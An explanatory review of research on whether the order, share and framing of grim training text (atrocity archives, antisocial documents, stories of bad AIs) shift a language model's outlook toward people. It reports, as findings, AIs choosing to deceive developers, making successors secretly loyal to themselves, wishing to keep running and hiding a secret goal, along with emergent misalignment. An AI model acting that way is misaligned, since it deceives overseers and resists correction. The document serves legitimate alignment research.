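# How the order, amount and framing of grim training text affect a language model's outlook toward humanity

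## What the question asks and how it can be measured

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further in conversation. Their corpora contain much of the written record of the harm people have done to one another: war chronicles, slave traders' ledgers, trial transcripts, survivors' testimony and propaganda. It is an open question whether training on such text can worsen a model's outlook toward humanity, meaning its stable tendency to judge, trust, predict and treat people well or badly across questions that its training did not cover.

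Suppose a developer has an archive of documents about a single massacre. The developer can add it at the start of training or near the end, and it can make up 0.1% of the text or 5%. The killings can be described by a mourner, by a chronicler who gives dates and numbers without judgement, or by a perpetrator who explains why the victims deserved it. The model can learn that the massacre happened under any of these arrangements. It is harder to know whether different arrangements also produce different dispositions, meaning patterns of response that hold across many prompts.

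### Order, proportion and framing

The order of training text can only be understood in terms of the stages of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built models from scratch using a fairly standard recipe. The first and longest stage was pretraining, on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Midtraining came next and was shorter, using 50 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text. The result was a base model, which can continue a document in almost any voice but has not been trained as an assistant. They then trained it as an assistant, a stage called post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

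Developers normally shuffle the documents within a training stage, so "early or late" mostly refers to which stage contains the text. Researchers who cannot afford pretraining take a finished model and train it further, either on a small, specific dataset (fine-tuning) or on a new body of raw text (continued pretraining). This is cheaper, but the text under study always comes at the end of training.

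Proportion is easy to misread because the same percentage can represent very different amounts of text. Tice and colleagues raised the share of one kind of document to about 1% of the pretraining data, which came to 5 billion tokens. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, also tested a 1% share, but their fine-tuning run had roughly 43 million tokens, so 1% was about 430,000 tokens. The two amounts differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, and the smaller one was added to a model that had already been trained. An effect at 1% in one design is therefore weak evidence about 1% in the other.

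Framing is how the same content is presented to the model: who speaks, what judgement they express, what purpose is stated and what format is used. It is hard to change the framing while keeping the content fixed. A perpetrator's account, for example, adds claims about the victims to the facts a chronicler would report, and leaves other things out. If the model changes after training on that account, either the voice or the added claims could be responsible.

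### Four things "outlook" can mean

A model can hold a grim forecast about humanity, such as a high chance of another genocide before 2050. It can show little trust in particular people or judge them harshly, for example by refusing an applicant a loan or attributing a colleague's complaint to spite. It can take on a hostile persona (the character its answers are consistent with) in conversation, for example by expressing contempt for the audience when a user asks for help with a speech. Or it can take harmful action, such as deceiving a partner or helping a user commit fraud.

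These outcomes can change separately. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on documents that describe AI users either as people who want to help others (the prosocial version) or as people who want to exploit them (the antisocial version). Each copy then played a trust game in which it starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. When the other player was an AI user with a record of ten fair exchanges, both versions forecast a return of about $15 if they sent everything, but the prosocial version trusted the user with about $8.60 and the antisocial version with about $3.70.

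Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found a different split. Their training shifted models' judgements of other people as well as of themselves, but at most 0.1% of answers to a standard set of open questions were misaligned. Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data such as insecure code, affects a model's persona and actions even when the training data contains no text about human nature.

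Knowledge of cruelty is also distinct from misanthropy, since a historian can study genocide without coming to dislike humanity. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how chatbots present Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, quotes an answer that calls one episode "one of the most horrible crimes in human history". The answer combined knowledge of the crime with condemnation of it, although how often the chatbots moralised varied a good deal with the language of the question.

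In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about an employee, Stephan, who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports it or keeps quiet. The model then completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". Human participants had named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what Stephan did. The model did so in at most 1% of its answers, but its share rose to between 55 and 93% when the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge. Gemma plainly has the concept of malice and applies it when the story supplies a reason, but it lacks the cynic's habit of assuming malice without evidence.

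The same result complicates the baseline, because in this story the model starts out more charitable than people do. If grim training text moved Gemma from 1% to 10%, the model would become darker but also more like the human respondents. Whether that counts as damage depends on how often real employees in Stephan's position act out of spite, which neither figure measures.

A model that expects another large war this century isn't necessarily misanthropic, because it may have the base rate right. A better sign of cynicism is a negative judgement when the evidence is favourable. The antisocial models of Kumar and colleagues attributed negative intent to 78% of benign requests, while no other version went above 2%. They also treated people worse than devices. After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, they sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record, whereas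 a player who merely expected to lose money would have treated the two alike. The gap was narrower in a second model, OLMo, which sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device. A model can also be too optimistic about people. The prosocial version still sent $4.30 to a person who had exploited ten partners in a row.

### The instruments

Most of the experiments rely on forced choice. A typical item from Tice and colleagues, who used 4,174 of them, puts an AI in charge of designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears compliant to evaluators. The model does not have to write anything. The researcher reads off which option the model finds more probable. With lettered options that means comparing the probabilities of the letters. With whole sentences as options, long answers tend to lose,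 because every further token multiplies in another probability below one. Wu and colleagues therefore average over the length of the reply:

$$S(a) = \frac{\log P(a_1 \mid q) + \log P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})}{n}$$

Here *q* is the situation together with the question, and *a* is a candidate reply with *n* tokens, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

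Forced choice is easy to run and repeat, and it works on base models that cannot hold a conversation. Its best-known weakness is that answers can change with the format of the question, so Tice and colleagues averaged each question over eight formats (four wordings, each in both answer orders). A harder problem to fix is that the model doesn't write the options, so one that would never bring up betrayal by itself must still give it a probability. The items above also concern an AI's conduct, so a study of outlook toward humanity needs new items about people. Kumar and colleagues wrote some about users, asking for example whether users typically want to benefit others or have purposes too varied to show a pattern.

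Personality questionnaires are the other common measure, and the one that recurs is TRAIT. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*. They started from 71 statements in two human questionnaires, one covering the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and the other covering the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They used GPT-4 and a database of everyday situations to expand these into 8,000 scenarios. Each scenario has four possible answers, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. In one agreeableness item, an anxious person called Areah asks to hold hands during a support group meeting. The answers range from taking Areah's hands gently to recommending a stress ball.

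Scenarios worked better than asking a model to describe itself. The models that Lee and colleagues tested refused about half the open-ended questions on the older human questionnaires. On TRAIT, they refused about 3% of the open-ended questions and none of the multiple-choice ones. Two psychology graduates who were shown 200 of the answers told the high ones from the low ones 97.5% of the time.

Still, swapping the positions of the answers changed the response on 28% of the Dark Triad items, and paraphrasing changed it on 17%. The bigger problem is that the scores measure more than a model's outlook toward people. "Cynical worldview" is one of three facets of Machiavellianism, along with lack of morality and strategic manipulativeness, and trust is one of six facets of agreeableness. A model can score higher on Machiavellianism because it has become more manipulative, with no change in its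 outlook toward people. When Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to act out various personalities, the three dark traits also correlated at 0.90 to 0.97, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 in human subjects. They suspect the prompts inflated the model's correlations, but three dark scores that rise together may still be closer to one finding than to three.

Researchers can use trust scenarios to ask a model about people directly. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations with five models. One scenario asks how many hours to leave children with a babysitter whose description signals high or low competence, kindness and integrity. Others involve a loan, a donation, a trip guide and a manager. The models responded to such cues almost mechanically. A competent manager scored 3.58 points higher than an incompetent one with the models,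 but only 1.57 points higher with human participants. Some models also favoured older and male loan applicants. Because the scenarios describe the person's character, they show how a model uses evidence about someone, but not what it assumes about a stranger. A trust game with no record of the other player comes closer to measuring that assumption.

Psychologists also use scales that ask people directly about their outlook toward humanity, and several groups have tried these on models. One item is "You trust others", which the test-taker rates for accuracy. *PHAnToM* (2024) records the replies of five older models: Falcon 7B chose "very accurate", GPT-3.5 chose "moderately accurate", Mistral 7B and Llama 2 chose the middle option, and Zephyr replied that it had no personal beliefs. It is hard to know what any of these answers measure.

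*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used a more indirect method, based on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements that includes a Cynicism scale. The researchers gave the model a short first-person biography and had it complete a sentence reporting whether a statement was true of that person. The inventory's built-in checks for careless answering led them to discard the results for Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time.

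The scores still have two limits. First, they are relative, with 50 set at the average of a population of language models, so a score of 50 on Cynicism doesn't show whether models in general are cynical. Second, the main evidence that the scores are valid is that they rise when the biography describes the trait. This shows that a model can play a cynic on request, but not how cynical it is without that request.

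Scores on the scales can also fail to match behaviour. The antisocial models of Kumar and colleagues scored lower than the other trained versions on a six-item scale of trust in people, but they sent more money to strangers with no record than the original model, which had not been trained on anything grim. *Predicting Human Trustfulness from Facebook Language* (2018) notes that the common trust questionnaires correlate highly with one another in people, so researchers who study people have less reason to worry about which one they pick.

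Free answers don't restrict the model to wording chosen by the researcher. For the sentence about Stephan, for example, Wu and Shi collected 100 completions per condition and had another language model sort them by motive. The grader is the weak point of this method. Its coding of the human answers agreed well with the original researchers' coding (a correlation of 0.91), but the comparison used totals for 16 combinations of motive and condition, so individual errors could cancel out. The comparison also covered only text written by people. Models seem to lean toward charitable readings, so the grader might also miss contempt when the wording is polite.

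### Whether anyone has run the experiment

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies the order, share or framing of text about human history and then measures a language model's attitudes to people. Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, but they did not cover blogs or news sites, so an informal attempt may exist.

The study closest to this question is by Kumar and colleagues. They started from 1,625 scenarios of everyday AI use and generated four versions of each document, with the same outline, names, task and genre but a different motive for the user. The user wants to help others, to exploit others, to get ahead by fair means, or just to finish the job. They also varied the share of antisocial documents, using 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100% of the training tokens. At 1%, the models endorsed the antisocial account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after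 training on ordinary web text alone. Kumar and colleagues measured trust, dark traits and harmful action as well as belief.

These documents differ from an archive of atrocities in ways that could matter a lot. They are about present-day chatbot users, and they repeatedly state a general finding about people, whereas an archive describes particular events and readers mostly have to generalise for themselves. The order of the text also never varies.

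In one control experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained two further models on emotional accounts of good and bad fortune that was nobody's fault. These models described users as manipulative in 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the antisocial version. Gloomy text alone was therefore not enough to produce the distrust, which seems to have come from what the antisocial model's documents claimed about people's intentions. If the same holds for historical text, a chronicle of earthquakes should have little effect on a model's view of people, but an archive of massacres could have more, because it is full of human intentions.

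Other studies each cover part of this design. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) put the same documents in two different orders late in pretraining and found that what came last mattered, but it measured refusal of harmful requests. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models on real Twitter posts and varied the share of junk, defined in one version as short, very popular posts and in another as shallow or attention-grabbing ones. They gave the models TRAIT but did not separately measure attitudes to people. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which learned only from Polish text written before 1918, produce antisemitic newspaper prose when the prompt names "the Jewish question"; given a neutral news opener, the larger model wrote a birth notice. That evidence consists of a handful of samples and a screen of neutral prompts for mentions of ethnic groups.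 *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), from a similar project, states that it did not systematically study the mix of its corpus.

The computing time required explains some of the gap. Testing every combination of the two positions, two shares and three tellings of the massacre archive would take twelve models, and Tice and colleagues put a single run of their fairly small model at about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. But only the six models with early placements need pretraining from scratch. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model in 22 to 30 hours on one graphics card, so a rough version of the six with late placements would take about a week on that card.

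## Theories of how reading shapes a model's dispositions

Until someone trains those twelve models, we can only predict how they would turn out from a general theory of how reading changes a model. Researchers have proposed several. A model may learn only which words follow which contexts. It may infer what kind of person is speaking and become more likely to speak as that person. It may absorb statements and later act on them, even in situations that look nothing like the original text. Or its tone may drift toward the tone of what it reads. More than one of these theories can be true, but they imply different effects from the massacre archive.

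### Words and their contexts

The most modest theory is that training on the archive makes a model better at continuing similar documents and changes nothing else. A prompt that resembles the archive would then bring out its vocabulary and judgements, but an unrelated prompt, such as a question about a loan application, would not. The samples from the Polish model *Wieszcz-XIX* roughly fit this pattern.

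If a model learns only to match words to their context, a larger share of grim text makes it write grim passages more fluently but doesn't make them appear in other contexts. Framing then matters only because a perpetrator and a mourner use different words, and order matters only because models partly forget text from earlier in training. This account works as a null hypothesis, since support for any rival theory requires an effect that word matching can't explain.

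### Inferring who is speaking

Predicting text well often requires a guess about its author. The blog post *llms roleplay characters* gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off mid-sentence. Continuing it well requires some idea of who writes such reviews, what bothers them and how they talk. Base models can be very good at inferring authorship. For Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalist gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B 143 words of a new article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee. The model named Lee as the writer, although the article was newer than the model, but it imitated him poorly. Base models do better with broad character types that recur in the training text, and the misanthrope is presumably one of them.

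On the simulator view, this is most of what a base model does: it has no character of its own and plays whichever author or character the text implies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit the idea to several earlier writers, among them Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022. Their own essay, written at Anthropic, extends it to finished assistants. Pretraining gives the model a large cast of personas, along with many hypotheses about the character called "the Assistant" who answers users. It could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works as evidence about which hypothesis is right. If *h* is a hypothesis about the Assistant, and training rewards the reply *y* to the input *x*, then

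$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

When a model is trained on a reply, the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted that reply become more probable and the others less probable. The model still has a range of possible Assistants, and a conversation can further change how probable each one is.

The same words can teach a model different lessons depending on what kind of narrator it infers from them. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act. A perpetrator's boast that stands alone comes from a contemptuous narrator, while the same boast in a trial transcript is part of a document whose compiler wanted the perpetrator convicted. The share of each kind of document determines how common each kind of narrator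 is among the characters the model learns.

The persona account allows early text a larger influence than the word-matching account does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions inside the model that track character traits form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from early versions still steer the finished assistant. So the model represents these traits early, but the paper doesn't show that early text determines how strong they are in the finished assistant.

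Critics say the persona account explains too much. Its main example is emergent misalignment, which it attributes to malicious people being more likely than decent ones to sabotage code. In the comments on the forum copy of *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly after training on such code. A co-author of the essay replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness (about a sixth of them open a file's permissions to everyone, unasked) and that the prediction concerns the change from the original model. The co-author also cited models that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states. The critic admitted that this result is harder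 to dismiss.

The objection is stronger for grim history, because the theory's prediction depends on who usually writes about massacres. Training on more such text should shift a model toward a more humane narrator if most of it comes from historians, survivors and prosecutors, and toward a crueller one if most of it is propaganda. Researchers testing the theory on this text would have to establish the mix of writers first, because otherwise either result would seem to confirm it.

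### A worked example

The effect of framing, proportion and order on an ideal reasoner can be shown with a small calculation. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the odds of a contemptuous narrator are 1 to 99. Each document in a batch is slightly more probable if the narrator is contemptuous, by a factor *f*. After *n* such documents,

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times f^{\,n}$$

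With *f* = 1.1, fifty documents multiply the odds by about 117. Documents that condemn the killing have a factor below one, here 0.95, and fifty of them multiply the odds by about 0.08.

| What the reader has read | Odds multiplied by | Final odds of a contemptuous narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 to 99 |
| 50 documents that favour contempt | 117 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50 documents that condemn | 0.08 | 1 to 1,300 |
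| Both batches, in either order | 9 | 1 to 11 |

The framing of a text determines the factor by which it changes the reader's opinion, and the proportion of such texts determines how many times that factor is applied. The order of the batches strongly affects the reader's opinion halfway through but not the final opinion, since 117 × 0.08 equals 0.08 × 117.

So if order changes a real model, the cause has to be the training procedure. A commenter on *the persona selection model* suggested that fine-tuning approximates this kind of reasoning, but that with the usual settings each new document counts for more than a document from pretraining, unless the developer mixes old text back in. Suppose training halves the weight of the earlier batch, which means taking the square root of its multiplier. The odds then end at about 1 to 3 when condemnation comes before contempt and about 1 to 120 in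 the reverse order, so reordering the same hundred documents changes the odds by a factor of about forty.

Something like this arithmetic does describe how models respond to examples in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits the odds *o* that a model adopts a persona with

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *b* stands for the starting odds, *N* is the number of examples, *m* is how hard the researchers push the model's internal activations toward the persona, and the other letters are fitted constants. With no push and α at zero, this has the same form as the worked example. With α above zero, each further example adds less than the one before. The formula predicted how many examples it takes for a persona to win out, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values. Examples in a prompt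 leave the model's weights alone, though, so the fit is only suggestive about training.

The illustration also treats the documents as independent, but fifty reprints of one pamphlet are much weaker evidence than fifty different pamphlets. More seriously, it assumes that a single narrator wrote everything the reader sees, while a real corpus has millions of narrators. A contemptuous pamphlet is strong evidence about the pamphleteer but hardly any about the Assistant who will later help someone with a tax form. If each pamphlet's factor for the Assistant is 1.001, fifty pamphlets change odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 94, though five thousand independent ones would still bring them to 1.5 to 1. Whether grim text can change an assistant by this route depends on how far that factor is from one, and nobody has measured it.

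### Statements that a model later acts on

A model can also use a claim from its training data that doesn't appear in the prompt, which is called out-of-context reasoning. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When a prompt asked for Pangolin's reply to a question about the weather, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine two documents, and it partly succeeded. Matching words can't explain the German replies, because an English prompt about the weather shares no keywords with the sentence about German.

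The models failed completely when each description came in a single wording, even with many repetitions, but succeeded once the researchers paraphrased each description 300 times. They also learned to favour the more reliable of two sources, although Berglund and colleagues showed this only for recalling descriptions, not for acting on them. For the archive, this suggests that token count is a poor measure of proportion. Forty witnesses who independently conclude that neighbours can't be trusted should have more effect than one witness copied forty times, and a credible speaker should have more effect than an unreliable one.

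Statements in training text can have a weak effect when they conflict with examples. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refuses all medical advice, plus statements that it should give advice about certain body parts. The statements raised the chance of an answer about those parts by roughly as much as going from 1% to 3%. Control experiments ruled out keyword matching as the cause. In a second task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion parameters, though all of these models are now old.

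What a model reads early may also change what it learns from later text. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models that had read descriptions of fictitious chatbots were easier to train to behave like one of them. The researchers also tested whether the models had worked out which chatbot they now resembled. One model identified itself as the matching chatbot, Axolotl, but did so less often as training went on, possibly because it was forgetting the descriptions. If this mechanism is real, a general claim about human treachery could have little effect when the model first reads it and more once later examples seem to support it. Placing the claim early would then strengthen its effect, the opposite of a simple recency effect.

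*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a March 2025 post by Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), applies this kind of reasoning to writing about AI. A model that learns to predict essays about how powerful AIs will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals, because it later learns that it is a powerful AI. Turner wanted developers to test this and, if it held, to filter such text, add more stories about good AIs, or mark stories about bad AIs with special labels. The post doesn't ask pessimists to stop writing. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the problem "pretty hypothetical", but Tice and colleagues have since found an effect of this kind in models they pretrained.

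The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group publishes scenarios about AI takeover, and critics had accused it of causing the problem it describes. It argues that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. As evidence, it notes that Claude 4 doesn't behave like the Terminator and that it shares Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet don't. The group also cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a cheat made it cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. Finally, it argues that one more scenario adds very little to the thousands of stories about AIs and millions about good or bad people. This last argument works for a single essay but not for grim history, which makes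 up a good part of those millions.

The argument about post-training has better support. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 stories and articles about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training. On questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. On realistic conversations, the good and bad versions mostly scored alike, and when the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three didn't differ significantly. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests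 that training on descriptions of failures may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid them.

This evidence covers one kind of document, about 340 million tokens, all added after pretraining. The effects could last longer if the stories came earlier or in larger amounts. Still, stories about an AI that betrays its users seem close to the best possible material for changing an AI's conduct. If their effects fade this quickly, a chronicle of the Thirty Years' War is less likely to have a lasting effect.

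### A drift in tone

According to the last account, grim text shifts the model in a grim direction, so everything the model writes comes out darker. This doesn't require the model to reason about the text's authors or claims.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible mechanism in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B using a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In several tasks, the add-on learned to push the model's activations along almost the same line whatever the text was, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar that was unrelated to the training. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to that direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Fine-tuning can therefore work by strengthening one general concept regardless of the text. A direction for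 bleakness may well exist too, since *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion can be read from the internal activations of base models as easily as from those of finished assistants.

On this account, a larger dose of grim text should have a stronger effect, and the most recent text should have the most influence because later training can counteract earlier training. The account also makes a more distinctive prediction about framing, that an elegy for the victims should do more harm than a killer's cheerful memoir because the elegy is sadder. The persona account implies the opposite, since the elegist plainly cares about people.

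The evidence so far favours the persona account on this point, since gloomy text alone produced little distrust in Kumar and colleagues' control experiment. But Wang and colleagues' finding doesn't depend on tone. A constant push could represent "people exploit each other" just as well as "sad". In that case, the finding describes how the model stores a lesson but doesn't identify the lesson. Each of Wang and colleagues' tasks also taught a single concept, which no real archive does.

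### From text about AI to text about people

Most arguments that training text can be self-fulfilling concern text about AI. Berglund and colleagues explain why that matters with an analogy from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he doesn't act on this until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Post-training teaches a model that it is an AI, so it can apply a sentence about what AIs do to itself. In one test that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. A sentence about what the Khmer Rouge did can't affect the model's conduct in this way, because it describes people rather than AIs.

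There are still good reasons to expect some effect. Assistants often borrow from human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues report that an internal feature strongly tied to emergent misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turner's post mentions a case in which a method for tracing answers to their training data linked an AI's expressed wish to keep running with a script about the computer HAL 9000. A commenter noticed that the next document on the list was a story about a man too exhausted to flee from a snake, so the model had apparently learned something about self-preservation from a human in danger.

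A model could also come to treat people as dangerous without identifying with anyone in the archive. Its users are people, so text about humans bears more directly on trust and prediction than text about AI, which needs an extra step. In their second task, Meinke and Evans trained models on short profiles of teachers from different countries, with statements about whether a country's teachers are mostly men or women. The statements shifted the sex that the models predicted for individual teachers, again weakly but systematically. A claim about a group can thus change what a model predicts about its members, so claims about human beings in general could change what it predicts about individual people.

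A more speculative theory is that the model could learn resentment. Marks and colleagues worry that if the Assistant seems to be forced to work, the model may give it the resentment a person in that position would feel, possibly toward humanity as a whole. *llms roleplay characters* similarly argues that nearly every persona in the training data resents mistreatment. Slave narratives and accounts of forced labour describe that situation in detail. On this theory, victims' testimony could do as much damage as perpetrators' memoirs if the model ever came to see its own position as similar to the victims'.

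The case against starts from the difference between a chronicler and an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to install a good assistant persona during pretraining, but this reduced misalignment only when post-training matched the format and content of the pretraining examples. Some values did carry over without appearing in post-training, and the assistant cited articles of its written constitution that it had seen only in pretraining. But the researchers had written that material for the persona they wanted, which is not true of a massacre chronicle. On a related account, discussed with the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, a model applies a lesson to a new situation only to the extent that it represents that situation as similar to the old one.

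The model may also learn little that is new from the archive. A reader who already knows about dozens of genocides doesn't learn much about human nature from one more. An archive of events also contains few of the explicit general statements that changed models' expectations in the experiments. Existing models have presumably read much grim history in its ordinary proportion, and Gemma still attributed more charitable motives to Stephan than people did. That is weak evidence about a corpus with ten times as much grim history, and post-training may partly explain Gemma's charitable answers.

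The difference between a chronicler and an assistant is a good reason to doubt that grim history produces a hostile persona or harmful action. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that such text makes a model trust users less or forecast a darker future, because a model can draw those conclusions without taking anyone's side. An experiment with the massacre archive could distinguish these effects by measuring both the assistant's trust in strangers and its own conduct. If the perpetrator's version reduced trust without changing conduct, the model would have learned a claim about people. If both got worse, it would more likely have taken on the narrator's character.

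## Pretraining experiments that vary the amount of dark material

The massacre archive would normally be a small part of a model's pretraining data, mixed in with the rest of the web. Only an experiment that trains models from scratch can reproduce those conditions. Tice and colleagues ran one with stories about AI systems, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran one with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. Both groups found that dark material made base models worse but in some cases improved the finished model.

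### Stories about good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are often about as capable as Llama 2, a 2023 model. The team trained the four main versions on almost the same amount of text and varied only the material about AI.

The baseline model read ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the researchers removed every document that a keyword list flagged as related to AI. The list flagged a document if it named HAL 9000 or OpenAI, or if it combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. The list was deliberately broad, and one discarded document was a podcast transcript that spends much of its length advertising a course on networking. The other two models read the unfiltered web plus invented documents,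 which made up about 1% of both the pretraining and midtraining data. These documents described AIs that behave badly for one model and AIs that behave well for the other.

To produce these documents, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 articles and podcast transcripts about AI safety and had it write 2,671 test questions. For each question, other models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the good option, and about 2,800 in which it takes the bad one. The documents took forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These held-out questions test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

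The table gives the share of questions on which each base model preferred the misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers. Random guessing would give 50%.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% good AIs | 9% | 6% |

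Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model expect worse behaviour from an AI, since removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points, and not at all on the held-out questions. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 points, and by 34 on the held-out questions. The bad examples multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 1.3, while the good ones divided them by about 8.

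Several things could explain why the good examples had a much larger effect. The web already contains many stories about AIs that turn on people but few natural examples of well-behaved AIs, so one more bad story adds little to what the model has read. Many of the good documents also show an AI considering the harmful option, seeing its appeal and turning it down, so the model learns what the temptation looks like as well as how to respond. The filtered model had read almost nothing about such situations, whether the AI behaved well or badly.

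Tice and colleagues accept that the effect may be large mainly because the targeted documents resemble the test. They also tried midtraining on about 880 million tokens of fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This had far less effect than 500 million tokens of the targeted documents. They suspect that too much of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters.

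An archive of atrocities also rarely contains explicit lessons about people, so it should change a model less per token than documents that do.

The 1% share is also hard to apply to history. Even the broad keyword filter linked only about 46 billion pretraining tokens to AI, so 5 billion invented ones were a large addition to the model's training text on that subject. But most text is about people in some way, so adding 5 billion tokens about massacres to a corpus of 500 billion would barely change its average picture of people. If grim history had a large effect at 1% of the corpus, it would probably be because the model gives such text unusual weight.

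The experiment's test is crude because each question offers only two options, one of them plainly bad. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model could become slightly less honest without its score changing. The researchers also trained each model only once because of the cost. Their error margins of one or two points therefore cover differences in how questions were formatted, but not chance variation between training runs. The rise from 45% to 51% could partly be due to chance, though the fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way.

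### The same stories, placed late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions in which the stories appeared only near the end of training. In one, 500 million tokens of stories appeared during midtraining. In another, the stories appeared in an extra stage after midtraining, which had a billion tokens in total. Those 500 million tokens were only 0.09% of the roughly 550 billion the model was trained on, but they still equal about 3,750 books of 100,000 words each. The models trained on the stories throughout had 5.5 billion tokens of them, eleven times as many.

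The next table gives the results on questions with matching documents, before and after post-training.

| Where the stories appeared | Bad AIs, base model | Bad AIs, finished model | Good AIs, base model | Good AIs, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| Very end | 74% | 46% | 1% | 15% |

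In the base models, later stories had a stronger effect in both directions. Late bad stories also did harm on the held-out questions. Spreading the bad stories throughout training had left the rate on those questions at 40%, but using them only in midtraining raised it to 60%, and using them at the very end raised it to 68%. The reassuring result in the first table therefore depends on where the stories were placed, and a much smaller amount of bad text can do more damage if it comes late.

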